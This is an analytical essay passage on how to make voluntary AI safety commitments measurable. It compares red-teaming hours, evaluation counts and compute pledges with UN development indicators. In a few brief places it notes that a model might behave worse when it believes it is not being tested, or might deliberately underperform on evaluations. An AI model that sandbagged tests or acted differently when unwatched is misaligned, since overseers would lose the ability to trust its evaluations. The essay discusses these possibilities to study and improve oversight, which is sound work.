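| A board committee that evaluates the auditors' reports | The board has no such committee | Does the committee have to do anything about a bad report? |

In each row, a company clearly breaks the promise only if it does almost nothing. An outsider could probably check whether a board committee exists, but not whether it reads the reports. Even checking that the committee exists is complicated for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, because two outsiders might disagree about which company's board needs the committee.

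The promise about hacking comes closest to describing an outcome the public cares about. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* traces the latest push for safety to a hack of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, over which OpenAI now faces a class action. Whether the same incident would break the accord today depends on what the companies promised. If they promised that their models will not hack anyone, it would. If they promised only to give their staff enough power to prevent hacking, OpenAI could reply that the staff had that power and the hack happened anyway. Drafters could test any clause against a past incident in this way, and rewrite the clause if they cannot agree on whether the incident would break it.

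The usefulness of the clause on auditors depends on what an auditor can see. Trump told reporters that these models are so complex that it is very hard for anyone to come in and examine them. If that is right, an auditor without deep access might be able to confirm only that the company has written down its controls. Desai (2026) asks in *Schellman CEO* who will audit the auditors, which is a fair question even though Desai heads a firm that sells such audits.

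A deadline for appointing an auditor would help, but only a little. If each company had to appoint one by 31 December, anyone could check on 1 January whether it had done so, but the auditor might not have started work. A deadline for publishing the first audit would be harder to meet without doing a real audit, particularly if the companies had agreed in advance what it must cover.

No one has announced any means of enforcement. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. But *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes him as saying that the companies will be "policing each other", and none of the promises in the table provides for one company to inspect another. Trump also said that an overseer would be named within days and suggested a committee of about ten people to oversee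 the effort. By mid-October the White House's AI task force had formally adopted its charter (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). A body of that kind could supply the missing definitions.

The signatories described the accord as a beginning. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told reporters that it "isn't the only thing we will ever do", and the text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. A vague first version is easier to excuse if a more precise one follows. But every signatory except xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments, and many of the gaps that Wang and colleagues found in those recur in the accord. The new promises do not specify what evidence would be enough, and Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, has signed the same text as OpenAI.

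### A readiness tier for AI safety measures

Labels like the UN's would have made some of this visible before anyone signed. The accord has no such system, and the idea of borrowing one from development statistics is an inference. It might work as follows.

| Tier | What it would require | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| I | An agreed method that most large developers use regularly, with similar results when outsiders repeat the test | The share of requests on a fixed list that a model refuses |
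| II | An agreed method that few developers use | A controlled trial of how much a model helps novices with laboratory work |
| III | No agreed method | Whether a model behaves worse when it believes nobody is testing it |

The tiers would mainly help companies be honest about what their promises can deliver. A company that promises to keep a model's "alignment" above some level would have to admit that it is relying on a Tier III measure. It could then promise something it can deliver, such as paying two outside groups to develop a test by a certain date and publishing their results even if they disagree. Funders could also use the tiers to see where a method is missing and where a good method exists but nobody is paying to use it. The UN's experience suggests that funders need to treat these as separate problems.

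The easiest way for companies to abuse the system would be to make promises only about Tier I measures and present this as rigour. Suppose there are ten important risks, and good measures exist for four of them. A company that drops the other six from its safety framework can report that all of its measures are ready, although it has stopped watching most of the risks. The UN's targets gave some protection against this, because statisticians could not delete a target that was hard to measure. An AI scheme would need a similar list of risks that companies must report on, even when the honest entry is "no method yet".

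A company could also work to keep a measure that makes it look bad in Tier III. Governments told their own statisticians to oppose sensitive indicators, and a developer whose model does badly on a test has a similar reason to call the method immature. A company could also try to promote a flattering test too early. Under the UN's system, the agency that develops a method has to ask a separate group to move the indicator up. An AI scheme could copy that rule, but it would be of little use if developers' employees filled the group.

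Ratings would also go out of date much faster than they do for child mortality. A test that gives reliable results for this year's models may be useless for next year's, so each rating should probably expire when a developer releases a substantially stronger model. Whoever runs the scheme would then have a lot of work to do, and the UN's unfunded surveys show the risk of agreeing to such work before finding the money.

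The easiest mistake would be to read a measure's tier as a grade of its value. Hours of red-teaming would reach Tier I quickly because everyone knows how to count hours. A second rating, for how closely a measure follows the risk, would make it harder for a company to advertise a high tier as proof of safety.

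## What the number counts: effort, activity or risk

A commitment can have an agreed method, regular data and a clear yes-or-no answer, and still count the wrong thing. Two of the best-known MDG targets, on drinking water and primary schooling, had this problem. Officials counted an activity that usually leads to the desired result, and researchers later worked out how often it didn't. The table compares these cases with red-teaming.

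| | Drinking water | Primary schooling | Red-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort (input) | Money spent on wells and pipes | Teachers hired | Hours of testing |
| Activity (output) | People using a protected source | Children finishing school | Flaws found and fixed |
| Result (outcome) | People drinking clean water | Children who can read | Less harm from the model |

The UN's indicators mostly measured activity. A promise of red-teaming hours is a commitment to effort, which is one step further from the lower risk that the public wants.

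### Water that nobody tested

The water target was to halve, between 1990 and 2015, the share of people without "sustainable access to safe drinking water". The World Health Organization (WHO) and UNICEF measured progress by counting the people who used an "improved" source, meaning one whose design should keep contamination out. Rivers and open wells did not count as improved, but piped water, boreholes, protected wells and collected rainwater did, even if nobody had tested the water.

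On 6 March 2012 the two agencies announced that the world had met the target five years early. Their statement, PAHO's *Millennium Development Goal drinking water target met* (2012), says that 89 per cent of people used improved water sources in 2010, one percentage point above the target. More than two billion people had gained access to such sources since 1990. The agencies cautioned that they had counted sources because nobody could measure water quality worldwide.

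Eight days later, *Global Access to Safe Water* (Onda, LoBuglio and Bartram, 2012) estimated how many people using unsafe water the count had missed. Onda and colleagues used tests for faecal bacteria from 2004 and 2005, which covered about 1,600 improved sources in each of five countries. Almost all the piped supplies in Jordan were clean, but only about a third of Nicaragua's improved sources other than household pipes were. They then used national statistics, such as income and rainfall, to predict contamination in other countries. They concluded that 1.8 billion people were using unsafe water in 2010, compared with 783 million in the official count.

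| Share of people without safe water | Official count | Adjusted for water quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 23% | 37% |
| Target for 2015 | 12% | 18% |
| 2010 | 11% | 28% |

On the adjusted figures, the world was still ten points short of a target that it had officially beaten.

Five countries are a small base for a global estimate. The number of people drinking contaminated water from improved sources could have been anywhere from 0.75 to 1.6 billion, although adding even the lowest figure would nearly double the official total. Onda and colleagues also had no tests from 1990, so they assumed that each type of source was as dirty then as in 2004. Their estimate therefore can't show whether wells and pipes became cleaner. The general point is better supported than the exact number. Bain, Cronk and colleagues (2014) reviewed many studies in *Fecal Contamination of Drinking-Water in Low- and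 Middle-Income Countries* and found that improved sources give some protection but do not guarantee clean water.

The new wells and pipes still did a lot of good. On the adjusted figures, the share of people with unsafe water fell by 9 percentage points, rather than the official 12. The compliance was partly hollow even though nobody had cheated. Onda and colleagues accept that the UN had no credible alternative indicator when it set the goals.

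The SDGs use a stricter measure. UN-Water's *Indicator 6.1.1* counts people as having safe water only if they have an improved source at home that supplies water when they need it, free of faecal and priority chemical contamination. By this standard, 2.1 billion people lacked safe water in 2024, according to UNICEF's *1 in 4 people globally still lack access to safe drinking water* (2025). Part of the increase from 783 million comes from the extra conditions, which exclude people who rely on a clean well down the road.

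The better measure has worse data, which were missing for more than half of the world's population. *Four billion people estimated to lack safe drinking water services* (Vonarburg, 2024) describes a study that therefore combined household surveys from 27 countries with satellite data. The study estimated that over four billion people lacked safe drinking water in 2020, more than twice the previous estimate by WHO and UNICEF. The new estimate is uncertain too. But the new indicator has helped to fill the data gap, and the United Nations largely credits it for the growing interest in testing water during household surveys.

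### Finishing school without learning to read

The schooling target was that by 2015 all children would be able to complete primary school. One indicator was the net enrolment ratio, which OpenEMIS (2018), an education data system, defines as the percentage of children of the official age who are enrolled. Another was the share of pupils starting grade 1 who reach the last grade. A child who attended school for six years without learning to read counted towards both.

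The world missed this target even by its own measure. According to the United Nations' *Goal 2*, enrolment in developing regions reached 91 per cent in 2015, but 57 million children of primary age were still out of school. The share of children finishing primary school did rise, from 77 per cent in 2000 to 84.5 per cent in 2015 and 88 per cent in 2024, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026).

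Learning lagged behind. UN News' *Ill-qualified teachers, poor access to schools at root of global education crisis* reports an estimate that about 250 million children were not learning basic skills, although half of them had spent at least four years in school. More recently, *Learning*, published on SCOPE by UNESCO's education monitoring team, found that four in ten children who finish primary school lack basic reading skills. The figure is eight in ten in low-income countries. If 88 per cent of children finish primary school and 60 per cent of those have basic reading skills, about 53 per cent of all children finish with those skills.

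Rapid enrolment may have been part of the cause. The UN Statistics Division reports that as many more pupils entered school around 2000, quality declined in many countries and more children had to repeat a year. The new pupils may still have learned more in crowded classrooms than they would have at home. But the target also drew attention away from the problem. Fukuda-Parr and colleagues report that it sidelined Education for All, an existing programme that had covered teaching quality, early childhood education and adult literacy.

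The SDGs added an indicator of learning, which measures the share of children who reach a minimum level in reading and mathematics at three stages of school, starting in grade 2 or 3. This is much closer to what parents want from a school, but few countries can report it for the youngest pupils. Even for the end of primary school, the latest global reading estimate available in 2026 was from 2019, when 58 per cent of pupils reached the minimum.

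In October 2023 the UN's expert group on indicators said that data had to cover at least 40 per cent of countries and of the population. *On the way forward for SDG indicator 4.1.1a* (Montoya and Crouch, 2024) reports that data for this early-grade indicator covered 20 per cent of countries and 16 per cent of people. The group moved the indicator from Tier I to Tier II. The Global Partnership for Education's *Statement on the downgrade of SDG 4.1.1a to a Tier 2 indicator* warned that the UN might drop it.

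Some supporters proposed accepting three other tests of young children that were already in use. Montoya, who directed UNESCO's statistics institute, and Crouch, who had helped create one of the three, objected. The tests mostly measured skills that come before reading comprehension, so a child could pass without reaching the agreed minimum. Many of the samples also didn't represent a whole country. Montoya and Crouch wanted to publish criteria first and admit only the tests that met them.

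The coverage rule had become a target itself, and the simplest way to meet it was to use easier tests. More countries would then have reported a less meaningful number. The indicator has survived, and the UN now has criteria for which tests qualify, but coverage is still much lower for the early grades than for older pupils. An AI regulator that required every company to report on a given danger would face similar pressure to accept whatever tests the companies already had.

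### What 1,000 hours of red-teaming can find

The value of an hour of red-teaming depends on how quickly the testers find flaws. In a simple model, they find a given flaw at a constant rate *r* per hour, and the chance that it survives *h* hours of testing is

exp(−*rh*)

Suppose a new AI model has 20 easy flaws and two hard ones. Testers find each easy flaw at a rate of 0.05 per hour, so a particular easy flaw takes 20 hours to find on average. The rate for each hard flaw is 0.0005 per hour, which means an average of 2,000 hours. The company fixes every flaw that its testers find.

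| Hours of testing | Easy flaws left, on average | Hard flaws left, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 2 |
| 10 | 12.1 | 1.99 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 1.90 |
| 500 | Almost none | 1.56 |
| 1,000 | Almost none | 1.21 |

The second 500 hours remove about a third of a flaw on average. After 1,000 hours, there is still an 85 per cent chance that at least one hard flaw remains. Reducing each hard flaw's chance of survival to 10 per cent would take about 4,600 hours.

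The testers would record about 20 flaws in the first 100 hours and, on average, fewer than one in the next 900. If both hard flaws exist, the testers have a 37 per cent chance of missing both for the whole 1,000 hours, so a manager who saw the drop might wrongly conclude that the model was almost clean. Someone who initially thought the model was equally likely to have these two flaws or no hard flaws should still see a 27 per cent chance that it has them after 1,000 hours without finding either. After 5,000 such hours, the chance would be below 1 per cent. Long testing is therefore good evidence of safety, but the time needed depends on how hard the worst flaws are to find.

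Only the product of *r* and *h* matters in this model. If careless testers find flaws at a tenth of the usual rate, their 1,000 hours are equivalent to 100 hours of good testing. A company that promises 1,000 hours has fixed *h* but can still choose *r*. Outsiders could judge the work much better if the company also published who the testers were, how much access they had, and what they found in each week of testing.

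The public will then test the model for much longer than the company did. Suppose people who want to misuse it spend 100,000 hours looking for flaws in the first month, and find them at a hundredth of the rate professionals do. That is equivalent to another 1,000 hours of professional testing, and gives each remaining hard flaw a 39 per cent chance of being found.

In practice, the rate isn't constant. Testers learn as they go, and they share blind spots. In the earlier example, the testers attacked a chatbot only in English, so their rate of finding the flaw in Welsh was zero, however many hours they worked.

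A company could estimate *r* by planting flaws without telling the testers. If they find eight out of ten in 1,000 hours, *r* is about 0.0016 for flaws of that kind, though real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones. Comparing two teams' findings is less reliable. If both find the same 20 easy flaws, the company might conclude that none are left, but both teams may have missed the hard ones.

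A company can also set its goal in terms of what testers find. When Anthropic (2026) revised its safety framework in February, it publicly set a goal of developing a red-teaming method that surpasses the combined contributions of the hundreds of people in its bug bounty, a scheme that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. Spending more hours on testing would not be enough to meet this goal. However, it is unclear from the wording whether ten minor flaws would outweigh one serious one. Anthropic also describes such goals as targets to grade itself against, not hard commitments.

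### Hours needed to break a model

A company or an outside tester could report how long testers needed to break the model, rather than how long they worked. In the example, the 22 flaws have a combined rate of about one per hour, so skilled testers would break the untested model after about an hour. Once the company has fixed the easy flaws, the combined rate falls to 0.001 per hour, and testers would need about 1,000 hours. A company that promised 1,000 hours of testing could report the same number of hours worked for both versions, even though the second is much harder to break.

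If testers measure time to success but give up after 1,000 hours without breaking the model, they have learned only that breaking it is probably slow. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, they can rule out only an average time of less than about 330 hours. The result also depends on the testers' skill, so a company that promised a long time to success would have a reason to hire bad testers.

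The measure also captures little of what happens after somebody succeeds. The first attacker might need 1,000 hours, but if they post the method online, everyone else may need only a few minutes. A developer would therefore also have to report how quickly it can detect and fix a flaw that has become public.

### Fifty evaluations that amount to two

The number of evaluations is an output measure, and evaluations differ greatly in how much they reveal. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes several kinds. The quickest compare a new model's scores on standard question sets with those of an older model the developer already judged safe. Others test for a particular skill that experts think attackers lack, such as laboratory technique. The most demanding simulate much of an attack, for instance by giving novices a harmless version of the task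 and measuring how much more often they succeed with the model's help.

A company that has promised 50 evaluations can count a quiz the same as a trial with human volunteers. The quiz is far cheaper, so the quota encourages the company to run quizzes.

It isn't obvious what counts as one evaluation. The Frontier Model Forum recommends asking the same question in several ways, such as "How do you synthesise this compound?" and "What is the procedure for creating this compound?", to check that the score doesn't depend on the wording. This is good practice, but a company short of its quota could count each wording as a separate evaluation.

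Tests with different names can also repeat each other. Suppose a company averages *n* test scores that are equally noisy, and the errors of any two have correlation *ρ*. The average is then only as precise as one from

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent tests. With 50 tests and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to about two. Adding another thousand similar tests wouldn't help much, because the figure can never exceed 1/*ρ*, which is also two. A company would learn more from a handful of tests that go wrong for different reasons.

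A low score is also hard to interpret without knowing how much effort the testers put into drawing out the model's abilities. The model may be unable to do the task, but it may also have refused, run out of time or deliberately done badly. If it completes a dangerous task on 5 per cent of attempts, an evaluation that allows one attempt will make it look mostly harmless. But an attacker who makes 20 attempts, and can recognise a success, has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts are independent. A promise to run evaluations should therefore state the number of attempts, the time limit and the tools the model can use.

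Some evaluations cannot change any decision. If a company's rule is to add safeguards when any of 50 evaluation scores passes a limit, and the first score passes it, the other 49 have no effect on that decision. They might still help the company design the safeguards, but they shouldn't add to the public's confidence that it chose correctly.

Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly, so those tests no longer support a strong argument that the risk is low, but they aren't enough to show that it is high either. Running ten more tests of the same kind would raise the count without settling the question. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results remained ambiguous, especially because stronger models were available by the time such studies ended. Even a better test can fail to inform a decision if it takes too long. Anthropic added safeguards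 as a precaution.

The company could address this by writing down, before each evaluation, which result would change which decision. Anyone could then count how many of the 50 evaluations had such an entry.

### No death rate for catastrophes

Researchers discovered the problems with the water and schooling targets because they could check the results directly, by testing a well for bacteria or asking a child to read a sentence. The data were late and patchy, but a catastrophe that has never happened leaves no such data at all. Anyone checking whether a company's 1,000 hours made its model safer therefore has to use a substitute. The main substitutes are incidents, near misses, expert estimates and structured arguments.

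Incident counts depend least on opinion because they record harms that have already occurred. They are most informative about catastrophes that would have similar causes. A rise in fraud committed with chatbots, for example, reveals little about the risk from biological weapons. The number of incidents also depends on how many people use the models. If the number of users doubles and incidents rise by half, incidents per user fall by a quarter.

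A near miss is an event that would have caused serious harm if one more protection had failed. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent safeguards to fail at once, and each fails one time in ten. On average, all three will fail once in 1,000 attempts, and exactly two will fail 27 times. A company would therefore usually have many warnings before a catastrophe. But if one weakness can defeat all three safeguards, the catastrophe might be the first sign of trouble.

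The number of near misses is also a dangerous target. A company that reports 40 may be looking harder than one that reports four, and a promise to reduce the number would reward companies for looking less. Promising to report every near miss within a set time is safer, as long as the company doesn't suffer for reporting many.

Experts can estimate the chance of a catastrophe directly, but nobody can easily tell which experts are right. Suppose one puts the risk at 1 per cent a year and another at 0.01 per cent. Both would expect a decade without a catastrophe, so ten such years would hardly help to choose between them. Even for drinking water, which laboratories can test, published estimates have differed by a factor of two. Expert estimates are useful for showing which assumptions people disagree about, but they would make a poor target because a company could choose experts who were already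 optimistic.

In a structured safety argument, often called a safety case, a developer states a claim such as "this model will not help a novice make a biological weapon", breaks it into steps, and gives evidence for each, such as incidents, test results and expert opinion. Critics can attack the weakest step and see how doubts add up. If the claim depends on five independent steps and each is 95 per cent likely to hold, the argument has only a 77 per cent chance of holding, which is far too low for a claim about mass casualties.

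Anthropic's risk reports, which it has promised to publish every three to six months, have a similar purpose. They are meant to explain how a model's abilities, the ways it could cause harm and the company's protections fit together, and to assess the overall risk. This is the most promising substitute because it makes the developer explain why its evidence matters. But a well-written argument can leave out a danger that nobody thought of, and a company can publish every report on time without reasoning well in any of them, so readers still have to judge the argument in each report, not just count the reports.

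### The case for counting effort

Promises about effort are attractive given how weak the substitutes are. Hours are easy to record, an auditor can check them against a payroll, and the company controls them. A company can guarantee that its staff will spend 1,000 hours looking for flaws, but it can't honestly guarantee that its model will never contribute to a disaster, because that also depends on attackers, other companies and luck.

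Luck also makes outcomes a poor way to catch careless companies. Suppose a careful company has a 1 per cent chance of a serious incident each year and a careless one has a 5 per cent chance. A regulator who waits for incidents will miss 95 per cent of the careless companies in any year, and will punish a few of the careful ones. If the careless companies also do much less testing, checking the hours spent on testing could identify most of them before an incident occurs.

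The first hours of testing also do the most good. In the red-teaming example, going from 10 hours to 100 cuts the average number of easy flaws from 12 to almost none. Those are the flaws an ordinary user is most likely to find. A promise of 100 hours would be a large improvement for a company that barely tests its models, but going from 500 hours to 1,000 adds much less.

The water target supports this argument too. WHO and UNICEF began developing a standard water test for household surveys in 2012, so if the UN had insisted on measuring clean water, it would have had to wait more than a decade for its target. Counting improved sources gave the UN a measure to use in the meantime. It also provided a base for the better measure, which still starts with whether a household has an improved source.

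WHO and UNICEF also disclosed what they had not measured, but readers could easily miss that caveat beneath the news that the world had met its target for safe water. A more accurate headline would have been that 89 per cent of people used an improved water source. An AI company could likewise state what it measured, reporting "1,000 hours of testing by 12 people, in English, using text only" instead of "1,000 hours of safety testing".

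## Baselines, denominators and what would have happened anyway

A company that says it has halved successful attacks on its chatbot also needs to give the baseline, which is the starting date for the comparison, and the denominator, which is the total used to calculate a share (here, the number of attempted attacks). Within a few years of first promising to halve extreme poverty, the UN had changed both the baseline and the denominator.

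### Three promises to halve poverty

At the World Food Summit in Rome in 1996, 186 governments pledged to reduce the number of undernourished people "to half their present level" by 2015. In the Millennium Declaration of 2000, governments promised to halve the proportion of the world's people who were hungry and the proportion living on less than a dollar a day. The UN then made these promises part of the first Millennium Development Goal, which it tracked as proportions of the population of developing countries, with 1990 as the baseline.

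The philosopher Thomas Pogge argued in 2010 that each rewording had made the promise easier to keep. The point of Pogge, in *Millions Killed by Clever Dilution of Our Promise*, rests on simple arithmetic. If a promise is to halve a share, the number of poor people it allows in 2015 is

*N* / 2 × (*P*₂₀₁₅ / *P*₀)

where *N* is the number of poor people at the baseline, *P*₀ is the whole population then, and *P*₂₀₁₅ is the whole population in 2015. If the promise is to halve the number, the limit is just *N* / 2. Demographers expected the world's population to grow by about 20 per cent between 2000 and 2015, so halving the share meant cutting the number by only about 40 per cent. They expected the population of developing countries to grow by 46 per cent between 1990 and 2015, which lowered the necessary cut to 27 per cent.

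| Promise | What has to halve | Poor people at the baseline | Poor people allowed in 2015 | Fall needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome, 1996 | Number | 1,656 million in 1996 | 828 million | 3.58% |
| Millennium Declaration, 2000 | Share of the world's people | 1,665 million in 2000 | 993 million | 3.39% |
| MDG 1 | Share of people in developing countries | 1,813 million in 1990 | 1,324 million | 1.25% |

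The last version allows 496 million more poor people than the first. Pogge (2003) separated the effects of the changes in an earlier lecture, *The First UN Millennium Development Goal*, using older figures that put the number of poor people in 2000 at 1,170 million. Halving that number would leave 585 million. Halving the poor's share of the world's people instead raises the limit to 694 million, moving the baseline back to 1990 raises it to 883 million, and counting only developing countries raises it to 937 million. The earlier baseline added 189 million, more than the other two changes combined.

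The backdated baseline mattered so much partly because of China, where the number of extremely poor people reportedly fell by 264 million in the 1990s. All of that progress counted towards the poverty target. The UN reported that East Asia and the Pacific had met the target in 1999, a year before the Millennium Declaration adopted it.

The result does not depend much on which data Pogge used. In both the 2003 and 2010 versions, the final wording required a cut of about 20 per cent in the number of poor people, even though the World Bank had revised its poverty line between them. The journal article, *The First United Nations Millennium Development Goal* (Pogge 2004), gives a figure of 19 per cent.

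The UN's wording has a reasonable defence. The Rome pledge was about hunger, and Pogge applied its wording to figures for poverty. For hunger itself, slides from Tropentag, a conference on tropical agriculture, show that the Rome pledge allowed 394 million undernourished people in 2015 and the Millennium Declaration allowed 480 million. The Declaration's promise is still weaker, but by 86 million people rather than 165 million. In 1996, the OECD's list of goals, which officials later merged into the MDGs, had already proposed halving the proportion of poor people, so the change from number to proportion may not have been meant to deceive.

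There is also a good case for using proportions, because they show how likely a person is to be poor, and Pogge does not object to them. His complaint is that governments kept the word "halve" when they changed what it applied to. They could have written the Rome pledge as a cut of about 58 per cent in the proportion. The 1990 baseline is harder to defend, because the Declaration had promised to reduce child and maternal deaths from "current rates", which in 2000 could not have meant the rates of 1990.

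Pogge goes too far in blaming the rewording for about 6 million extra deaths a year, because that assumes governments would have kept the harder promise. As Pogge predicted, they were soon able to announce success. CROP, a research programme on poverty, quotes the World Bank as reporting that developing countries had reached the target in 2010. But poverty kept falling. By the UN's final count for the MDGs, about 836 million people were extremely poor in 2015, close to the 828 million that the Rome wording would have allowed. Hunger, the subject of the Rome pledge, fell much less. The softer target gave governments credit they had not earned, but it is not clear that it slowed their progress.

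An AI company could backdate a baseline in the same way. Suppose attackers could get past its safeguards in 40 per cent of attempts in 2024 and 22 per cent in 2026. If the company now promises to halve the 2024 rate by 2027, it has to reach 20 per cent, and nine tenths of the promised reduction has already happened. The number of attempts can also grow, as a population can. If it triples while the company halves the rate, successful attacks rise by half.

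### A hundred million slum dwellers

The MDG target on slums had neither a baseline nor a denominator. The target was a "significant improvement" in the lives of at least 100 million slum dwellers by 2020. About 767 million people in developing countries lived in slums in 2000, so it covered roughly 13 per cent of them.

In 2010 the UN reported that more than 200 million slum dwellers had gained better water, better sanitation, or more durable or less crowded housing. That was twice the target, reached ten years before the deadline. But the number of people living in slums had risen to about 828 million.

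Neither figure is a good guide to what happened, because cities were growing quickly. The share of city dwellers in developing countries who lived in slums fell from 39 to 33 per cent. If it had stayed at 39 per cent, about 980 million people would have lived in slums in 2010, 150 million more than did. That difference is a more useful estimate of the improvement, though the share might have fallen anyway as countries became richer.

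A fixed number is easy to understand, and the people making the promise know how much work they have agreed to. It becomes less demanding as the problem grows, though. A promise to fix 100 flaws a year might be impressive for a company with one chatbot, but it would mean little if the company later had thousands of AI agents writing software.

### Equal percentages from unequal starting points

Percentage targets keep up with a growing problem, but they can be unfair to those who start furthest behind. Devpolicy's *Why the MDGs are both too ambitious and not ambitious enough* (2013) quotes an example from Jan Vandemoortele, who helped put together the Millennium Development Goals. A country that cuts child deaths from 10 to 5 per 1,000 births achieves a 50 per cent fall, while one that cuts them from 250 to 200 achieves only a 20 per cent fall, although it has prevented ten times as many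 deaths per birth.

The UN had set the percentage targets for the whole world, but its reports usually judged individual countries and regions against them. The economist William Easterly argued in 2007 that this was unfair to Africa, where many countries started with the highest rates of poverty and child death. The UN's 2012 scorecard rated sub-Saharan Africa's progress as insufficient on all but two targets.

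Judging every country by the absolute fall would be unfair in the other direction, because a country with 10 child deaths per 1,000 births cannot cut deaths by 50 per 1,000. Poor countries may also have some cheap options left, such as vaccines and bed nets, that richer countries have already used. The best comparison depends on what each country could realistically have done, which neither kind of target measures.

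In the Devpolicy article, Terence Wood suggests giving each country a target based on its own past. A country that had been reducing poverty by one percentage point a year would aim for two. This is fairer to slow starters, but a fast year makes the next target harder to meet if that target is based on it. A company that expected its targets to be set this way might put off some safety improvements until after the baseline year.

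Requiring AI companies to reduce dangerous answers by the same percentage could favour careless companies. Suppose one company's model gives dangerous answers to 20 per cent of test requests and another's does so for 0.2 per cent. The first might halve its rate by copying safeguards that the second introduced years ago, while the second would need new research to halve its own. Setting the same maximum rate for both would avoid rewarding the first company for its bad start.

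### Before and after 2000

If a target only continues an existing trend, meeting it does not show that the promise achieved anything. According to Devpolicy, the UN set many of the Millennium Development Goal targets, including the one on child mortality, by projecting forward the rate of improvement from earlier decades. The world then missed the child mortality target, which shows that even an unambitious target can be missed if progress slows.

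Researchers can look for a promise's effect by comparing the pace of progress before and after it. Wood describes a study by Sakiko Fukuda-Parr and Joshua Greenstein which found that, for the few targets with enough older data, improvement in sub-Saharan Africa tended to speed up after 2000. Faster progress could still count as insufficient on the UN's scorecard, because it measured distance from the target.

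The results for the SDGs are less encouraging. *How is the world doing on the SDGs?* (Kharas, McArthur and Onyechi, 2024) examined 24 indicators with data for at least 100 countries. Progress sped up after 2015 on only three: new HIV infections, access to HIV treatment, and access to electricity. It slowed on nine and did not change on eight. Yearly deaths of children under five fell from 6.1 million in 2015 to 4.9 million in 2022, but progress slowed significantly in 42 low- and middle-income countries and sped up in only 20. The pandemic cannot fully explain these results, because many of the shortfalls were visible before 2020.

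Neither comparison can settle whether the goals worked. African economies were growing faster after 2000 and several countries had their debts cancelled, both of which would probably have helped without any goals. Progress could also slow even if the goals helped, because gains often get harder as a country approaches the limit. A country where 98 per cent of homes already have electricity can't repeat the gains of the previous decade. And because nearly every country had the same goals, there was no similar group without them for comparison.

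AI companies offer a slightly better comparison, because some sign commitments and others don't. An outsider could compare how much testing the two groups did before and after the signing date. However, companies that were already planning more tests are probably more willing to sign, so the comparison would still overstate the commitment's effect.

### Twenty per cent of which computing power?

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. It promised to give the team, over four years, 20 per cent of the computing power it had "secured to date".

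The last three words fix the denominator at July 2023. If the company's stock of computing power tripled every year, it would be 27 times as large after three years, and 20 per cent of the original stock would be 0.74 per cent of the new one. The pledge could also mean that OpenAI would spread the 20 per cent over the four years, at 5 per cent of the original stock a year. After three years, that yearly amount would be under 0.2 per cent of the stock. Many people who heard "20 per cent" probably imagined a fifth of the company's computing power each year.

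A fixed amount did have the advantage that the team could plan around it, and it would not shrink if the company had a bad year. This made little difference here, because OpenAI dissolved the team within a year, in May 2024, after both of its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote on leaving that the team had been struggling to get computing power. *Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20 per cent and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests. The pledge did not commit OpenAI to publishing any accounts, so outsiders learned this from people who had worked there.

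A newer proposal sets the commitment as a percentage, so that it grows with a company's computing power. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ptd (2026) suggests that companies devote 25 per cent of their computing power to safety by the time their models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of ability. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169.

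Both numbers come from comparisons with nuclear power. Safety accounts for roughly 20 to 30 per cent of the capital cost of many nuclear plants, and 25 is the midpoint. For the score, ptd assumes that danger doubles with every five points. The worst nuclear disaster cost about $700 billion, and the most damaging AI attack so far cost perhaps $3 billion to $6 billion, at a time when the best public model scored 169. The gap is about seven or eight doublings, which gives a score of between 203 and 208. ptd calls the doubling assumption heavily simplified and inaccurate. Readers can at least dispute the reasoning behind these figures, which they couldn't do with an unexplained round number, but the share of a nuclear plant's cost spent on safety is weak evidence of how much research an AI company needs.

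The share also depends on what counts as safety work. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an invented example of how a company might report its use of computing power:

| Use | Share of computing power |
|---|---|
| Research to make models more capable | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Idle | 7% |
| Automatic checks for misuse | 4% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% |

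If the misuse checks count as safety work, this company uses 8 per cent of its computing power for safety and needs another 17 percentage points to reach 25 per cent. It could get there by relabelling about a quarter of its capability research. It might not have to lie, since research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it safer in some ways and easier to sell. The company could also measure its commitment against research computing power alone, a quarter of which is only 17 per cent of its total computing power.

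Dean and Larsen admit that no clear definition separates safety research from capability research. They would set a maximum for capability work instead of a minimum for safety work, and count anything that makes models more capable as capability work, even if it also makes them safer, so that ambiguous cases count against the company. The company would still gain from mislabelling capability work, so they also want an auditor to check the figures. Each report would describe, for example, 30 projects not labelled as capability research, chosen at random in proportion to the computing power they use. If a tenth of that computing power were mislabelled, the sample would include at least one mislabelled project about 96 per cent of the time, though the auditor would still have to recognise it as capability work. If only 2 per cent were mislabelled, the sample would include one about 45 per cent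 of the time.

The effect of even an honest 25 per cent could depend on what the company would otherwise have done with that computing power. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. If the company takes the extra safety share from capability research, more capable models arrive later, which gives safety researchers more time. Taking it from customers doesn't change when those models arrive.

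Taking the share from capability research is not always better. In Gan's model, taking it from customers, mostly at the start, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the risk was lower to begin with. Both results are within one percentage point of those under the best rule tested that also cuts capability research. These figures depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research produces results, which nobody knows. But a company could easily state where its safety share will come from, which would help outsiders judge whether the pledge is likely to slow anything down.

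### Six weeks or three days

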